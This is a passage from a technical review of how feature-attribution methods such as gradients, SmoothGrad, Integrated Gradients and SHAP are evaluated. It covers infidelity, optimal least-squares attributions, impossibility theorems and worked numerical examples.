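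Reducing an explanation's max-sensitivity can also reduce its infidelity, but does not always do so. In Yeh and colleagues' experiments on digits, SmoothGrad cut the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. When they widened the smoothing further, max-sensitivity kept falling but infidelity began to rise.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object that such measures count changes in the network itself against the attribution method. In their demonstration, uniform noise of up to 0.05 per value caused a network to misclassify about half of the altered copies of an image, and noise of up to 0.06 raised the share to 85 percent. A faithful attribution may well have to change when the network's response changes that much. Bhatt and colleagues partly avoid the problem by comparing x only with data points that have the same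 model output, but few such points may lie within a small radius.

Kiourti and colleagues instead train a generator for each image to produce similar images that keep the same predicted class and a similar logit for it. They then average the distance between the attributions. They tested this measure on accurate and inaccurate networks for three image datasets. It ranked the attribution methods in the same order for both kinds of network, while the ranking by sensitivity changed. On small colour photographs, for example, Integrated Gradients ranked last by sensitivity for the accurate network and fourth for the inaccurate one.

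Their criticism is sound, but inputs with similar outputs can have different gradients. The function x₁x₂ equals 1 at both (1, 1) and (2, 0.5), yet its gradient is (1, 1) at the first point and (0.5, 2) at the second. A method that reports both gradients correctly would still get a worse score. The stable ranking is also weak evidence of objectivity, because the formula doesn't put attributions on a common scale, so a method with small attributions will tend to look stable on any network.

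A better check is to measure infidelity again at nearby inputs, using the attribution recomputed at each one. Yeh and colleagues define robust infidelity as the highest value within the radius. For the function with the kink, the gradient jumps from (4, 1) at the input (1, 1) to (0, 1) at (0.4, 1), so its max-sensitivity is at least 4 for any radius that includes both points. But the gradient's infidelity is zero at both points for perturbations too small to reach the kink, so the jump reflects a change in the function's slope rather than an error in the attribution.

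## Why different methods win at different radii

For any neighbourhood distribution, a least-squares formula gives the attribution with the lowest infidelity. This best attribution changes as the radius grows. A method does well at radii where its scores are close to the best ones, so the fidelity curves of different methods can cross.

### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Write a(δ) for the actual change under a perturbation δ. Finding the φ that minimises the infidelity, mean((φᵀδ − a(δ))²), is ordinary linear regression, in which the perturbations are the explanatory variables and the actual changes are the outcomes. The fit has no intercept, because a perturbation of zero changes nothing. Setting the derivative with respect to φ to zero and solving gives

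φ* = E[δδᵀ]⁻¹ E[δ·a(δ)]

where E means the average over the neighbourhood distribution. E[δδᵀ] is a d × d table that holds each feature's mean squared movement on its diagonal and the mean products of two features' movements elsewhere. With a single feature, the formula reduces to mean(δa) / mean(δ²).

Yeh and colleagues proved this result in a slightly different form, in which the average gradient between x and x + δ replaces the actual change. This form shows that φ* is a weighted average of the network's slopes across the neighbourhood. Sarpong and Commey give the regression version.

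The same algebra gives the cost of using any other attribution:

infidelity of φ = infidelity of φ* + (φ − φ*)ᵀ E[δδᵀ] (φ − φ*)

No linear attribution can have an error below the first term. If the features vary independently with the same variance σ², the second term is σ²‖φ − φ*‖², so the method whose slopes are closest to φ* has the lowest error.

### One function at several radii

The function with the kink, 4·max(0, x₁ − 0.5) + x₂, shows how the winner changes. Starting at (1, 1), let x₁ move by a random amount drawn uniformly from −r to r while x₂ stays fixed. The output changes by 4δ for any step that stays above the kink, and by −2 for any downward step longer than 0.5. The best slope for x₁ is 4 for radii up to 0.5. Beyond that it is

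φ₁* = 2 + 1.5/r − 0.125/r³

which falls towards 2, because almost half of the draws then land on the flat part of the function.

The gradient has a slope of 4 at every radius, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) has a slope of 2. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 has a slope of 3.37, because its noise leaves x₁ above the kink 84 percent of the time. The gradient has the lowest error up to r ≈ 0.76, SmoothGrad from there to r ≈ 2.16, and Integrated Gradients at larger radii. The best method changes where φ₁* is halfway between two methods' slopes. The table gives normalised errors.

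| r | Best slope | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.00 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.38 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.208 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 2.73 | 0.365 | 0.235 | 0.250 | 0.192 |
| 4 | 2.37 | 0.642 | 0.443 | 0.342 | 0.325 |

Integrated Gradients has the lowest error of the three methods at r = 4 because the other two get worse faster as the radius grows, though its own error is also higher there than at any smaller radius in the table. Its result is close to the best possible, but it still leaves a third of the mean squared change unexplained.

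Which method has the lower infidelity depends on the shape of the neighbourhood as well as its size. When x₁ could only fall, by up to 1, the infidelity was 0.33 for Integrated Gradients and 0.67 for the gradient. When x₁ can move by up to 1 in either direction, it is 0.83 for Integrated Gradients and 0.33 for the gradient. The order reverses because the slope stays at 4 along the upward steps.

### Familiar methods as special cases

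Yeh and colleagues show that several existing methods minimise infidelity for particular perturbations. If each perturbation moves one feature by a tiny amount ε, the best score for that feature is the change in output divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this score approaches the partial derivative, so the best attribution approaches the gradient.

If each perturbation instead moves one feature all the way to its baseline, the best attribution for that feature is the resulting drop in the network's output, which is the occlusion score. Occlusion then has zero infidelity, however nonlinear the network is, because each score has to match only one change in output.

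When the only perturbation is the jump from the input to the baseline, E[δδᵀ] has no inverse and many attributions tie. In the function with the kink, the jump from (1, 1) to (0, 0) lowers the output by 3. The slopes (2, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 3) all predict this exactly. Every method that satisfies completeness, including Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, does too, so this test can't distinguish between them.

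Shapley values come from masking random sets of features. The probability of drawing a particular set of k features is proportional to

(d − 1) / (C(d, k) · k · (d − k))

where C(d, k) is the number of sets of that size. The formula divides by zero when k = d, so it has to be read as giving infinite weight to masking everything, which forces the contributions to add up exactly to the total fall. For the function x₁x₂ at (1, 1), a fit to the single-feature masks alone gives the occlusion scores, (1, 1). Requiring the contributions to add up to the total fall of 1 changes the fit to (½, ½), the Shapley values.

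Gaussian noise leads to SmoothGrad. Han and colleagues derive this from Stein's lemma, which states that for Gaussian noise with variance σ²,

E[δ·f(x + δ)] = σ² E[∇f(x + δ)]

Since E[δδᵀ] is σ² times the identity matrix, φ* is the average gradient over the noisy copies. If a benchmark measures infidelity with Gaussian noise, no attribution can beat SmoothGrad with the same σ and enough samples.

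This match holds only for Gaussian noise. For uniform noise between −r and r on one feature, the best average weights the slope at distance δ in proportion to r² − δ², so slopes near x count most. For the function with the kink at r = 1, an unweighted average over the same interval gives a slope of 3 instead of 3.38.

SmoothGrad is also more practical than fitting φ* by regression, because one backward pass returns all 150,528 partial derivatives for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Regression needs at least as many perturbations as features, and for a photograph of that size E[δδᵀ] has about 23 billion entries. Yeh and colleagues had to group ImageNet pixels into 2 × 2 blocks to save memory.

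### Eight methods as local fits

Han and colleagues extend this idea to eight methods. In their framework, an explanation is the simple model g that minimises an average loss over a neighbourhood of x. g is linear for all eight methods, so the methods differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss.

Of the two losses, squared error compares the outputs of g and the network f, and gradient matching compares their slopes by averaging ‖∇f − ∇g‖² over the neighbourhood. A linear g has the same slope everywhere, so its best match under the second loss is the network's average gradient over the neighbourhood.

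| Method | Neighbourhood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as σ approaches 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x times a random number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient × Input | x times a random number between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
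| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to x | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with the Shapley weights above | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One random feature at a time | Squared error |

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise instead of switching features off, and KernelSHAP estimates SHAP scores by weighted regression. Occlusion fits the scheme loosely, because its target is the drop in output when the feature is set to zero rather than the output itself. Han and colleagues checked the table on a network that estimates a country's life expectancy. They explained 100 of its predictions with both Captum's version of each method and the corresponding fit, and the two gave very similar scores.

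DeepLIFT falls outside the framework because it can produce different scores for two networks that compute exactly the same function, and a fit to their outputs could not tell them apart. A tester can still measure DeepLIFT's infidelity, but can't predict the radii at which it will do well, because the method has no neighbourhood to base a prediction on.

The best attribution depends on the loss as well as the neighbourhood. By Stein's lemma, squared error and gradient matching give the same answer under Gaussian noise, but they usually differ along the path from the input to the baseline. In the function with the kink, if x₁ falls from 1 by a random amount drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, gradient matching gives the Integrated Gradients slope of 2. Squared error gives 2.75, with an infidelity of 0.15 instead of 0.33. Integrated Gradients is therefore not the best predictor of output changes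 even on its own path. It is exact for the full jump but has larger errors at the steps in between.

Han and colleagues also use a sine wave to show what masking can miss. The function sin(πx) is 0 at both x = 1 and x = 0, so occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives the feature a score of 0 at x = 1. That score is correct for that replacement, but the slope at x = 1 is −π, so even a small change to x changes the output. Han and colleagues recommend noise-based methods for continuous features and masking for on/off features.

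### The no-free-lunch theorem

Han and colleagues use this framework to derive a "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that every linear explanation of a nonlinear network fails in some neighbourhood. They define the distance d(f, G) between the network f and a class G of simple models as the maximum loss, over the input space, of the member of G whose maximum loss is lowest. The theorem states that if an explanation g* fits well in one neighbourhood of x, some other neighbourhood of x contains a point where the loss of g* is at least d(f, G).

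To prove this, let the adversarial input be the input where g* has its largest loss, and let the second neighbourhood be the uniform distribution along the straight line from x to that input. The largest loss of g* in this neighbourhood is its largest loss anywhere, which can't be smaller than the largest loss of the best member of G.

For the function with the kink, raising x₁ from 1 to 2 increases the output by 4, and lowering it from 1 to 0 decreases the output by 2. A slope of φ predicts changes of φ and −φ, so its errors are |4 − φ| and |φ − 2|. These add up to at least 2, so every slope is off by at least 1 for one of the two changes. The gradient, with a slope of 4, predicts the increase exactly but is off by 2 for the decrease. Integrated Gradients, with a slope of 2, does the reverse.

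The theorem is weaker than its name suggests. If the network is linear, d(f, G) is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. For other networks, the adversarial input may be too far from x for the failure to matter in practice. The theorem also bounds only the largest loss in the second neighbourhood, so the average loss there can still be small. Most importantly, it doesn't imply that any other method does better where g* fails, so a tester can't use it to predict that two fidelity curves will cross. A tester who knows how φ* changes with the radius can predict this from the formula for the extra loss from departing from φ*.

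The theorem also doesn't rule out a procedure that is best at every radius, such as refitting φ* for each neighbourhood. But refitting gives different scores for each neighbourhood, so a user who wants a single heatmap still has to choose a radius.

### How smoothing changes the result

*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains the effect of smoothing by breaking the network's output into waves of different frequencies. Taking a gradient multiplies each wave by its frequency, which exaggerates the high-frequency waves. Averaging over noise suppresses waves whose wavelength is short compared with the width of the noise. Together the two operations favour a middle band of frequencies, and wider noise moves that band towards lower frequencies.

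A function with one slow wave and one tiny ripple shows the effect:

f(x) = sin(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x)

The ripple never changes the output by more than 0.01, but at x = 0 it accounts for 10 of the total gradient of 11. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.01 removes the ripple almost completely and gives a slope of 1.

| Step from x = 0 | Actual change | Predicted from the gradient | Predicted from SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
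| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The gradient and the SmoothGrad slope can also have opposite signs. At x = 0.00314, where the ripple is falling, the gradient is −9 and the SmoothGrad slope is still 1.

Mehrpanah and colleagues regard such contradictions as a fault in the explanations. They propose either using a standard noise level, chosen by how well the filter matches the network's frequencies, or combining maps from many noise levels. Neither remedy is needed for predicting changes in output. The slopes of −9 and 1 are each correct at their own radius, and combining them would produce a score that doesn't correspond to any particular radius.

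In a local test, more smoothing helps until it is wider than the test requires, then hurts. The table shows this for the function with the kink, tested with steps of up to 2.

| SmoothGrad's σ | Slope for x₁ | Normalised error at r = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 4.00 | 0.365 |
| 0.25 | 3.91 | 0.341 |
| 0.5 | 3.37 | 0.235 |
| 1 | 2.77 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 0.204 |

With steps of up to 0.5 the gradient is already exact, and any smoothing makes it worse.

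The digit experiment in which Yeh and colleagues widened SmoothGrad's radius, from 0.1 to 2.0, followed the same pattern. They also proved an upper bound on the infidelity of a smoothed attribution:

infidelity after smoothing ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average infidelity before smoothing

C₁ is small when the network's actual changes vary little between neighbouring inputs, relative to the attribution's errors. C₂ is small when those errors point in different directions and cancel. The stated condition is that C₁ is at most 1/√2, but the fraction's denominator is positive only if C₁ is below ¼. Smoothing is certain to help only when the fraction is below 1.

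Even then, the comparison is with the unsmoothed attribution's average infidelity over nearby inputs, which can differ from its infidelity at x. In the function with the kink, for example, the gradient at (1, 1) is exact for steps of up to 0.5, but the gradient at (0.6, 1) is inexact for downward steps larger than 0.1.

### Infidelity on trained networks

Yeh and colleagues compared existing methods with attributions fitted to the same perturbations used in the test. The table shows mean infidelities over 50 digit images, after fitting the scale factor β.

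| Attribution | Jump to a noisy baseline | Masked squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.12 | 2.38 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.84 | 1.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.75 | 1.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, smoothed | 1.52 | 1.72 |
| SHAP | not tested | 1.20 |
| Fitted to noisy-baseline jumps | 0.51 | not tested |
| Fitted to masked squares | not tested | 0.46 |

The fitted attributions score best on both tests, which Yeh and colleagues describe "as expected". Their scores are useful estimates of the lowest infidelity a linear attribution can achieve. On the noisy-baseline jumps, the gradient's infidelity is about eight times that estimate, and SmoothGrad's is less than four times.

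The least-squares formula also shows what the winner of the noisy-baseline test consists of. With Gaussian noise around a black baseline, the best attribution works out as

φ* = ḡ + λx

where ḡ is the average gradient over images of static, x is the digit image itself, and λ is a number that makes the predicted total fall approximately right. The formula contains no gradient taken anywhere near the digit. Yeh and colleagues praise this attribution's heatmaps for clearly showing the digits, but a multiple of the image will show the digit whatever the network does with it. A low score in this test is therefore poor evidence about the network's behaviour near x.

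Han and colleagues tested their theorem by ranking features and then altering the lowest-ranked ones, which should barely affect the prediction if the ranking is good. They set the features to zero or added Gaussian noise to them. On the life-expectancy network, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input did best when features were set to zero, while SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when noise was added. They found consistent results with the highest-ranked features, with other models and on a second dataset about home-equity credit.

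This experiment supports the theorem less than it appears to, because the same split would occur in a linear model, to which the theorem doesn't apply. In a linear model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, and the five methods that did best when features were zeroed rank them by that product. Adding equal noise to each feature changes the output in proportion to the weight alone, which is how the gradient ranks features. The difference comes from units, so all seven methods would agree on a linear model once their scores were converted to slopes.

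Satkiewicz and colleagues recently compared attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They perturbed the photographs by replacing square patches with uniform random values between −1 and 1, the full range of the pixel scale, and they rescaled each attribution before scoring it. Of the three networks, PVT is attention-based, and the other two use convolutions and ReLU.

| Attribution | ResNet-50 | VGG11 | PVT |
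|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 83.3 | 100.1 | 8.9 |
| SmoothGrad | 66.9 | 52.0 | 8.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 66.8 | 75.8 | 12.6 |
| DeepLIFT | 73.2 | 85.7 | 13.1 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 18.5 | 4.5 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 16.3 | 6.3 |
| Pullback ascent | 5.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 |

Integrated Gradients beats the gradient on ResNet-50 and VGG11 but loses to it on PVT, so the ranking of methods can change between networks even when the perturbations are the same.

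The last three rows show methods that Satkiewicz and colleagues introduce or adapt. Gradient ascent takes five steps of length 20 in the direction that raises the class score, and uses the total displacement as the attribution. It therefore uses gradients from well outside the photograph's immediate neighbourhood, which may explain why it beats the plain gradient on all three networks at perturbations this coarse.

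The same researchers propose soft pullback, which runs a modified backward pass. At each ReLU unit, it multiplies by the probability that the unit would be on if Gaussian noise were added to its input, whereas the gradient multiplies by 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. For the function with the kink, this gives exactly the same slope as SmoothGrad. In a deep network the two differ, but soft pullback still approximates an average over a neighbourhood in one pass. Pullback ascent repeats soft pullback for five steps.

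The size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. If the researchers fitted β to the test's own perturbations, the mean squared change on ResNet-50 must be at least 83.3, which gives pullback ascent a normalised error of 0.065 or less. Such a low error is hard to reconcile with its faithfulness correlation of only 0.38 on the same network, although that score used grey patches instead of random values. Knowing the mean squared change would help resolve the discrepancy. The ranking also applies only to large patches, because at a small enough radius the plain gradient must win on all three networks.

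*FRInGe* uses much smaller perturbations, 50 draws of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.02. Its variant of Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path towards an input for which the network gives all classes equal probability. On six ImageNet networks, the variant was competitive on infidelity, but its clearest gains came on a different measure. It is unsurprising that the clearest gains weren't on infidelity, because the best attribution under that noise is SmoothGrad with σ = 0.02, and most of the path lies much farther from the original input. The plain gradient isn't guaranteed to do well either, because the noise is about one or five gray levels, depending on the pixel scale, and both are well beyond ResNet-50's 10 percent departure scale.

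Tests that use only the ranking of the pixels also depend on the perturbation. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) reports that the existing metrics ranked SmoothGrad first on every convolutional network it tested. When the images were changed with the paper's own, more natural-looking perturbation, Grad-CAM or FullGrad (a gradient method that also counts the network's constant terms) came first.

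### When a method is tested on its own perturbations

A method wins by construction when it is scored on the perturbations it was fitted to. SmoothGrad has this advantage under Gaussian noise, and occlusion has it when the tester masks one feature at a time. Yeh and colleagues confirmed that SHAP had the lowest infidelity under the Shapley weighting, but on masked squares its infidelity was more than twice that of the attribution fitted to squares. Neither result shows which method is better in general.

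A fitted method can also score best by overfitting the perturbations it is tested on. With 150,528 features and 1,000 perturbations, regression can normally match all 1,000 output changes exactly and still predict new ones badly. The perturbations used for scoring should therefore be drawn separately from those used for fitting. Han and colleagues held back a fifth of their perturbations for this reason, and note that the LIME implementations they know of don't hold any back.

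Han and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by arguing that looking for the best explanation is futile until someone specifies the neighbourhood, and that the right explanation is then the one fitted to it. This argument is convincing when the explanation's intended use determines the neighbourhood. If a lender wants to tell applicants how a change in income of up to $2,000 would affect their scores, an attribution fitted to such changes wins because it describes the effects the lender wants to report.

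A small user study by Yeh and colleagues shows both sides of this. They trained two classifiers on images with a picture of a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people tried to work out from heatmaps which was which.

| Attribution | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
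| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Fitted to the removal of either half | 0.00 | 88% |

The fitted attribution's infidelity of zero is unsurprising, since thousands of scores had to match only two changes. Its 88 percent is real evidence, because the fit did not use the participants' answers. But the researchers could choose those two perturbations only because they already knew that the answer was one half or the other. A developer looking for an unknown fault lacks that knowledge, and an attribution fitted to the wrong regions could hide the fault.

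The defence therefore depends on choosing the neighbourhood before seeing the methods' scores, and for reasons unrelated to the methods. Including φ* in the comparison is also useful wherever it is practical to compute. If a method's error is far above that of φ*, better slopes exist for this use. If the error of φ* is also high, as it is at r = 4 in the function with the kink, no set of linear scores will predict the output well, and the user needs a smaller radius or a different kind of explanation.

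## Testing whether attributions answer questions about local behaviour

Some uses of an attribution need only a yes-or-no answer, which demands less than a numerical prediction. For example, a credit applicant may only want to know whether a higher income would raise their score. The sign question is whether raising a feature within a radius r of its current value raises the output when all other features stay fixed. The dependence question is whether the output changes at all when the feature moves within that radius.

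### What counts as raising the output

The sign of an attribution score can be tested strictly or on average. In *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022) use a strict test, in which a positive score passes if every increase in the feature within radius r raises the output and every decrease lowers it. A negative score passes if the reverse holds. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) compare averages. They count the output as increasing with the feature if its mean over feature values up to r above the current one is higher than its mean over values up to r below.

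The two versions can disagree. Potyka and colleagues discuss an anomaly detector whose output probability is the logistic function of x². From x = −0.5, the output falls from 0.56 to 0.50 as x rises to 0, then climbs to 0.73 at x = 1. Under the strict version, a negative score is right for radii up to 1 and wrong beyond that, because the output returns to its starting value at x = 0.5 and then exceeds it. This limit is 2|x|, so at x = −0.05 it is only 0.1. Under the average version, a negative score at x = −0.5 is right at every radius, because decreasing x by any amount gives a higher output than increasing it by the same amount.

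Potyka and colleagues prove that the gradient of a differentiable classifier passes the strict test at some radius. A partial derivative is the limit of the change in output divided by the step, so if it is positive, the ratio is positive for all small enough steps. They also prove that a method fails the test if any of its scores has the opposite sign to the gradient's. The test ignores scores of zero, so an attribution that scores every feature zero passes despite giving no information. The gradient can also be zero where the output does increase with the feature, as for x³ at x = 0.

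In logistic regression, the sign of a feature's weight shows whether increasing that feature raises or lowers the predicted probability. Potyka and colleagues found in experiments that SHAP and LIME can both mislead in this setting, though LIME was robust overall. For SHAP, a likely cause is that contributions were not converted to slopes, since a feature's contribution has the opposite sign to its weight whenever its value is below the baseline.

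### Guessing as the standard of comparison

Bilodeau and colleagues treat an attribution as evidence in a hypothesis test. A user sees the scores at x but not the network, and applies some rule to choose between yes and no. The rule can be a threshold, a comparison between features or anything else that uses the scores, including the division that turns contributions into slopes. Two numbers grade it:

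sensitivity = lowest chance of answering yes, over all networks for which yes is true

specificity = lowest chance of answering no, over all networks for which no is true

Answering yes with probability p, regardless of the scores, gives a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p. These add up to 1, so a rule beats guessing only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. For a perfect rule, they add up to 2. For the dependence question, the test compares networks in which the feature has no effect with networks in which its effect is at least ε, so it doesn't require distinguishing zero from an arbitrarily small effect.

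The theorem applies to attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the output minus the baseline or average output, and linear if its scores for a sum of functions are the sum of its scores for each function. For any such method and any moderately rich class of models, sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Neural networks are easily rich enough, because their behaviour far from x can change without changing near x.

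### Three networks with the same scores

The proof constructs networks that behave differently near x but have identical scores. The table illustrates this with a single feature. Each function joins the listed outputs with straight lines, so a small ReLU network can represent it exactly.

| Function | x = 0 | x = 0.4 | x = 0.8 | x = 1 | x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising near 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |
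| Falling near 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Flat near 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input is x = 1. With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients gives the feature a score of 1 for all three functions, because the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. SHAP, with reference inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, gives the feature a score of 0.5 for all three, because each function averages 0.5 over that interval.

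A user who sees only these scores has to treat the three functions alike. If the user answers yes to the sign question with probability p, the answer is right with probability p for the rising function and 1 − p for the falling function, so the two probabilities sum to 1. The same holds for the dependence question when the flat function is compared with either of the others. The gradients at x = 1, which are 1, −1 and 0, distinguish all three functions.

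The same adjustment works for a network f with many features. For each feature i, let hᵢ be a function of that feature alone that is zero within r of xᵢ and averages −cᵢ over the baseline. Adding all the hᵢ to f does not change it near x. Since hᵢ depends only on feature i, completeness gives that feature a score of 0 − (−cᵢ) = cᵢ. By linearity, the new score of feature i is its old score plus cᵢ. The cᵢ can be any numbers, so a suitable choice gives any network any target scores without changing its behaviour near x.

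This requires a baseline that lies at least partly outside the radius, and a model class that allows such corrections. Linear models don't allow them, because a linear function that is zero over an interval is zero everywhere. The no-free-lunch theorem also relies on behaviour far from x. It limits how well an explanation can fit a network, whereas this theorem limits what a user can infer from the scores.

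### The gradient at a small enough radius

The gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and corrections far from x leave it unchanged. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, when r is small enough, the gradient can be used to decide a question about steepness, namely whether the largest change in output within r of x, divided by r, is at most ε/2 or more than ε.

Every differentiable function has a radius at which its gradient is reliable, but no single radius works for all of them. The earlier function sin(x) + 0.01·sin(1000x) has a gradient of −9 at x = 0.00314, but increasing x by 0.1 from there increases the output. If the application determines the radius, this result doesn't guarantee that the gradient is reliable at that radius.

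### The experiment on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They used eight tabular and image datasets, with ten retrained networks for each dataset and 20 test inputs. To find the true answers, they ran the network with one feature set to each of 20 evenly spaced values, within 10 percent of its range on either side of its current value.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients were near chance almost everywhere. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The results were similar for radii from 1 to 50 percent of the range.

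For users of these methods, the experiment is more worrying than the theorem. Sensitivity and specificity are minimums over a whole class of models, so one contrived pair of networks is enough to bring their sum down to 1, even if the scores give the right answer for every network anyone has trained. Bilodeau and colleagues also have an average-case result, but unlike the experiment, any such result depends on an assumed probability distribution over models, which may not resemble what training produces.

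SHAP and Integrated Gradients may have done poorly partly because their scores measure contributions to the output rather than slopes. Even on a linear model, using raw SHAP contributions to answer the sign question gives the right answer only about half the time. This objection doesn't apply to the theorem, which covers rules that convert the scores to slopes, but a repeat of the experiment should report results for converted scores.

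Single pixels are also hard features to test. If every slope in a photograph has magnitude 0.01, moving one pixel value by a tenth of its range changes the output by 0.001, which can be smaller than the rounding error in a 16-bit network. Moving a 16 × 16 block of one colour channel by the same amount changes the output by 0.256 if the slopes all have the same sign. People reading a heatmap usually want to know about a region, so the failure on single pixels is weak evidence about the questions they care about. The theorem doesn't explain why the gradient failed on images either. A radius of 1 percent may have been too large for the gradient's guarantee to apply.

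### Replies to the theorem

*InstaSHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) argues that a SHAP score is the value of a function at a point, not its slope, which makes gradient-like tests of a single score "ill-posed". For example, in the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, the SHAP score of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). This score is 0 at x₁ = 0.25, but the function's slope with respect to x₁ there is −2π, so a user would be wrong to take the zero to mean that x₁ has no influence.

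Enouen and Liu suggest computing the score at many values of the feature. At x₁ = 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 the scores are 0.31, 0 and −0.31, so the output is falling. When the features don't interact, the change in this score equals the change in the output. They acknowledge that this doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about the scores at a single input.

Recomputing SHAP scores at an altered input takes more computation than running the network there once, and it gives the user the same information about the output. This is because SHAP scores are complete, meaning that they add up to the output at that input minus the baseline average. For x₁x₂ with a baseline of (0, 0), raising x₁ from 1 to 1.1 at x₂ = 1 changes the scores from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.55). The output rises by 0.1 but the first score rises by only 0.05, so the user has to add the changes in both scores to get the full change.

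*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that if a method is complete and linear, and gives a score of zero to any feature with no effect on the output, its scores stay close to Gradient × Input, within a gap that depends on the Hessian. For Integrated Gradients, let M be the largest curvature between the baseline and the input, and D the distance between them. The average slope along the path then differs from the slope at the input by at most ½MD, so a converted score larger than ½MD in absolute value must have the same sign as the gradient. This bound does not cover the falling function in the table, because its slope jumps from 2.75 to −1 at x = 0.8.

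Another response is to abandon completeness and linearity. *Prospector Heads* (2024), which introduces an attribution method for large models, cites the theorem as a main reason for doing so. This particular proof therefore doesn't apply to the method, but that doesn't show that the method's scores are any better for answering questions about local behaviour.

SHAP scores can also mislead about whether a model's output depends on a feature. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a regression model with two features that range from −0.5 to 1.5. At one input, SHAP gives the first feature a score of 0 and the second a score of ½, although changing the first feature can move the output by more than the chosen tolerance. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) finds misleading scores even in models whose output can't change faster than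 a fixed rate. Both papers define relevance over a feature's whole range, so their examples don't show how often SHAP fails within a small radius.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses a different problem from Bilodeau and colleagues' similarly titled paper. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rely on different ones, so a feature ranking can't be faithful to each model and also stay the same across them. A local test examines one fixed network, so the ranking doesn't have to stay the same across models.

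### Assumptions that make an explanation informative

The theorem leaves open how much a user must know about a model before its attributions become useful. To study this, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) compare two sets of models in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*. The first contains every model that fits the user's background knowledge and gives the observed output at x. The second contains only those that would also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if, with positive probability, a random sample of other inputs allows a pattern of outputs that some model in the first set produces but no model in the second does.

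| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on the slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on the slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one-feature trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

The gradient is uninformative for differentiable functions because a small enough alteration around x can give a function any gradient there without changing its outputs on a finite sample. Limiting how fast the slope changes prevents this, but limiting only the slope itself does not, because the slope can still change over an arbitrarily short distance. If a feature's slope at x is g > 0 and can change by at most β per unit of distance, then increasing the feature by s changes the output by at least gs − ½βs².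 The output is therefore certain to rise for any step shorter than 2g/β, which is 0.3 when g = 0.3 and β = 2.

A ReLU network has no finite β, because its slope jumps at the boundaries of its linear regions. Günther and colleagues also prove that the gradient is informative if the user knows that it is stable around x, as it is when x lies inside a linear region.

SHAP scores at x depend only on the average output and on the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with x. A deep enough tree can match any finite sample using tiny cells that avoid all those points, so the scores don't rule out any outputs on that sample. But a tree of depth K has at most 2^K different outputs, or 8 for a depth of 3, so it can't match every larger sample. Günther and colleagues show that both the gradient and SHAP results hold for any finite number of explained inputs, so collecting more explanations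 doesn't make the uninformative cases informative.

An explanation is "uninformative" here if it doesn't let the user rule out any behaviour with certainty, which doesn't mean that it misleads on most networks. In Günther and colleagues' example, tiny wiggles added to a linear function can give it any gradient at x, so the gradient is uninformative even though the function is almost linear. But if the wiggles never exceed 0.001, the change in output over a step of 0.1 still gives the underlying slope to within 0.02.

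Informativeness is a weak requirement, because an explanation meets it by ruling out some behaviour in a tiny neighbourhood. Günther and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. Their result for shallow trees doesn't show that SHAP answers the sign question for such trees, and their framework covers only tabular data. They rightly recommend that whoever supplies an explanation also supply what is known about the model's complexity or stability, since the recipient can't conclude much without it.

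### Asking the network directly

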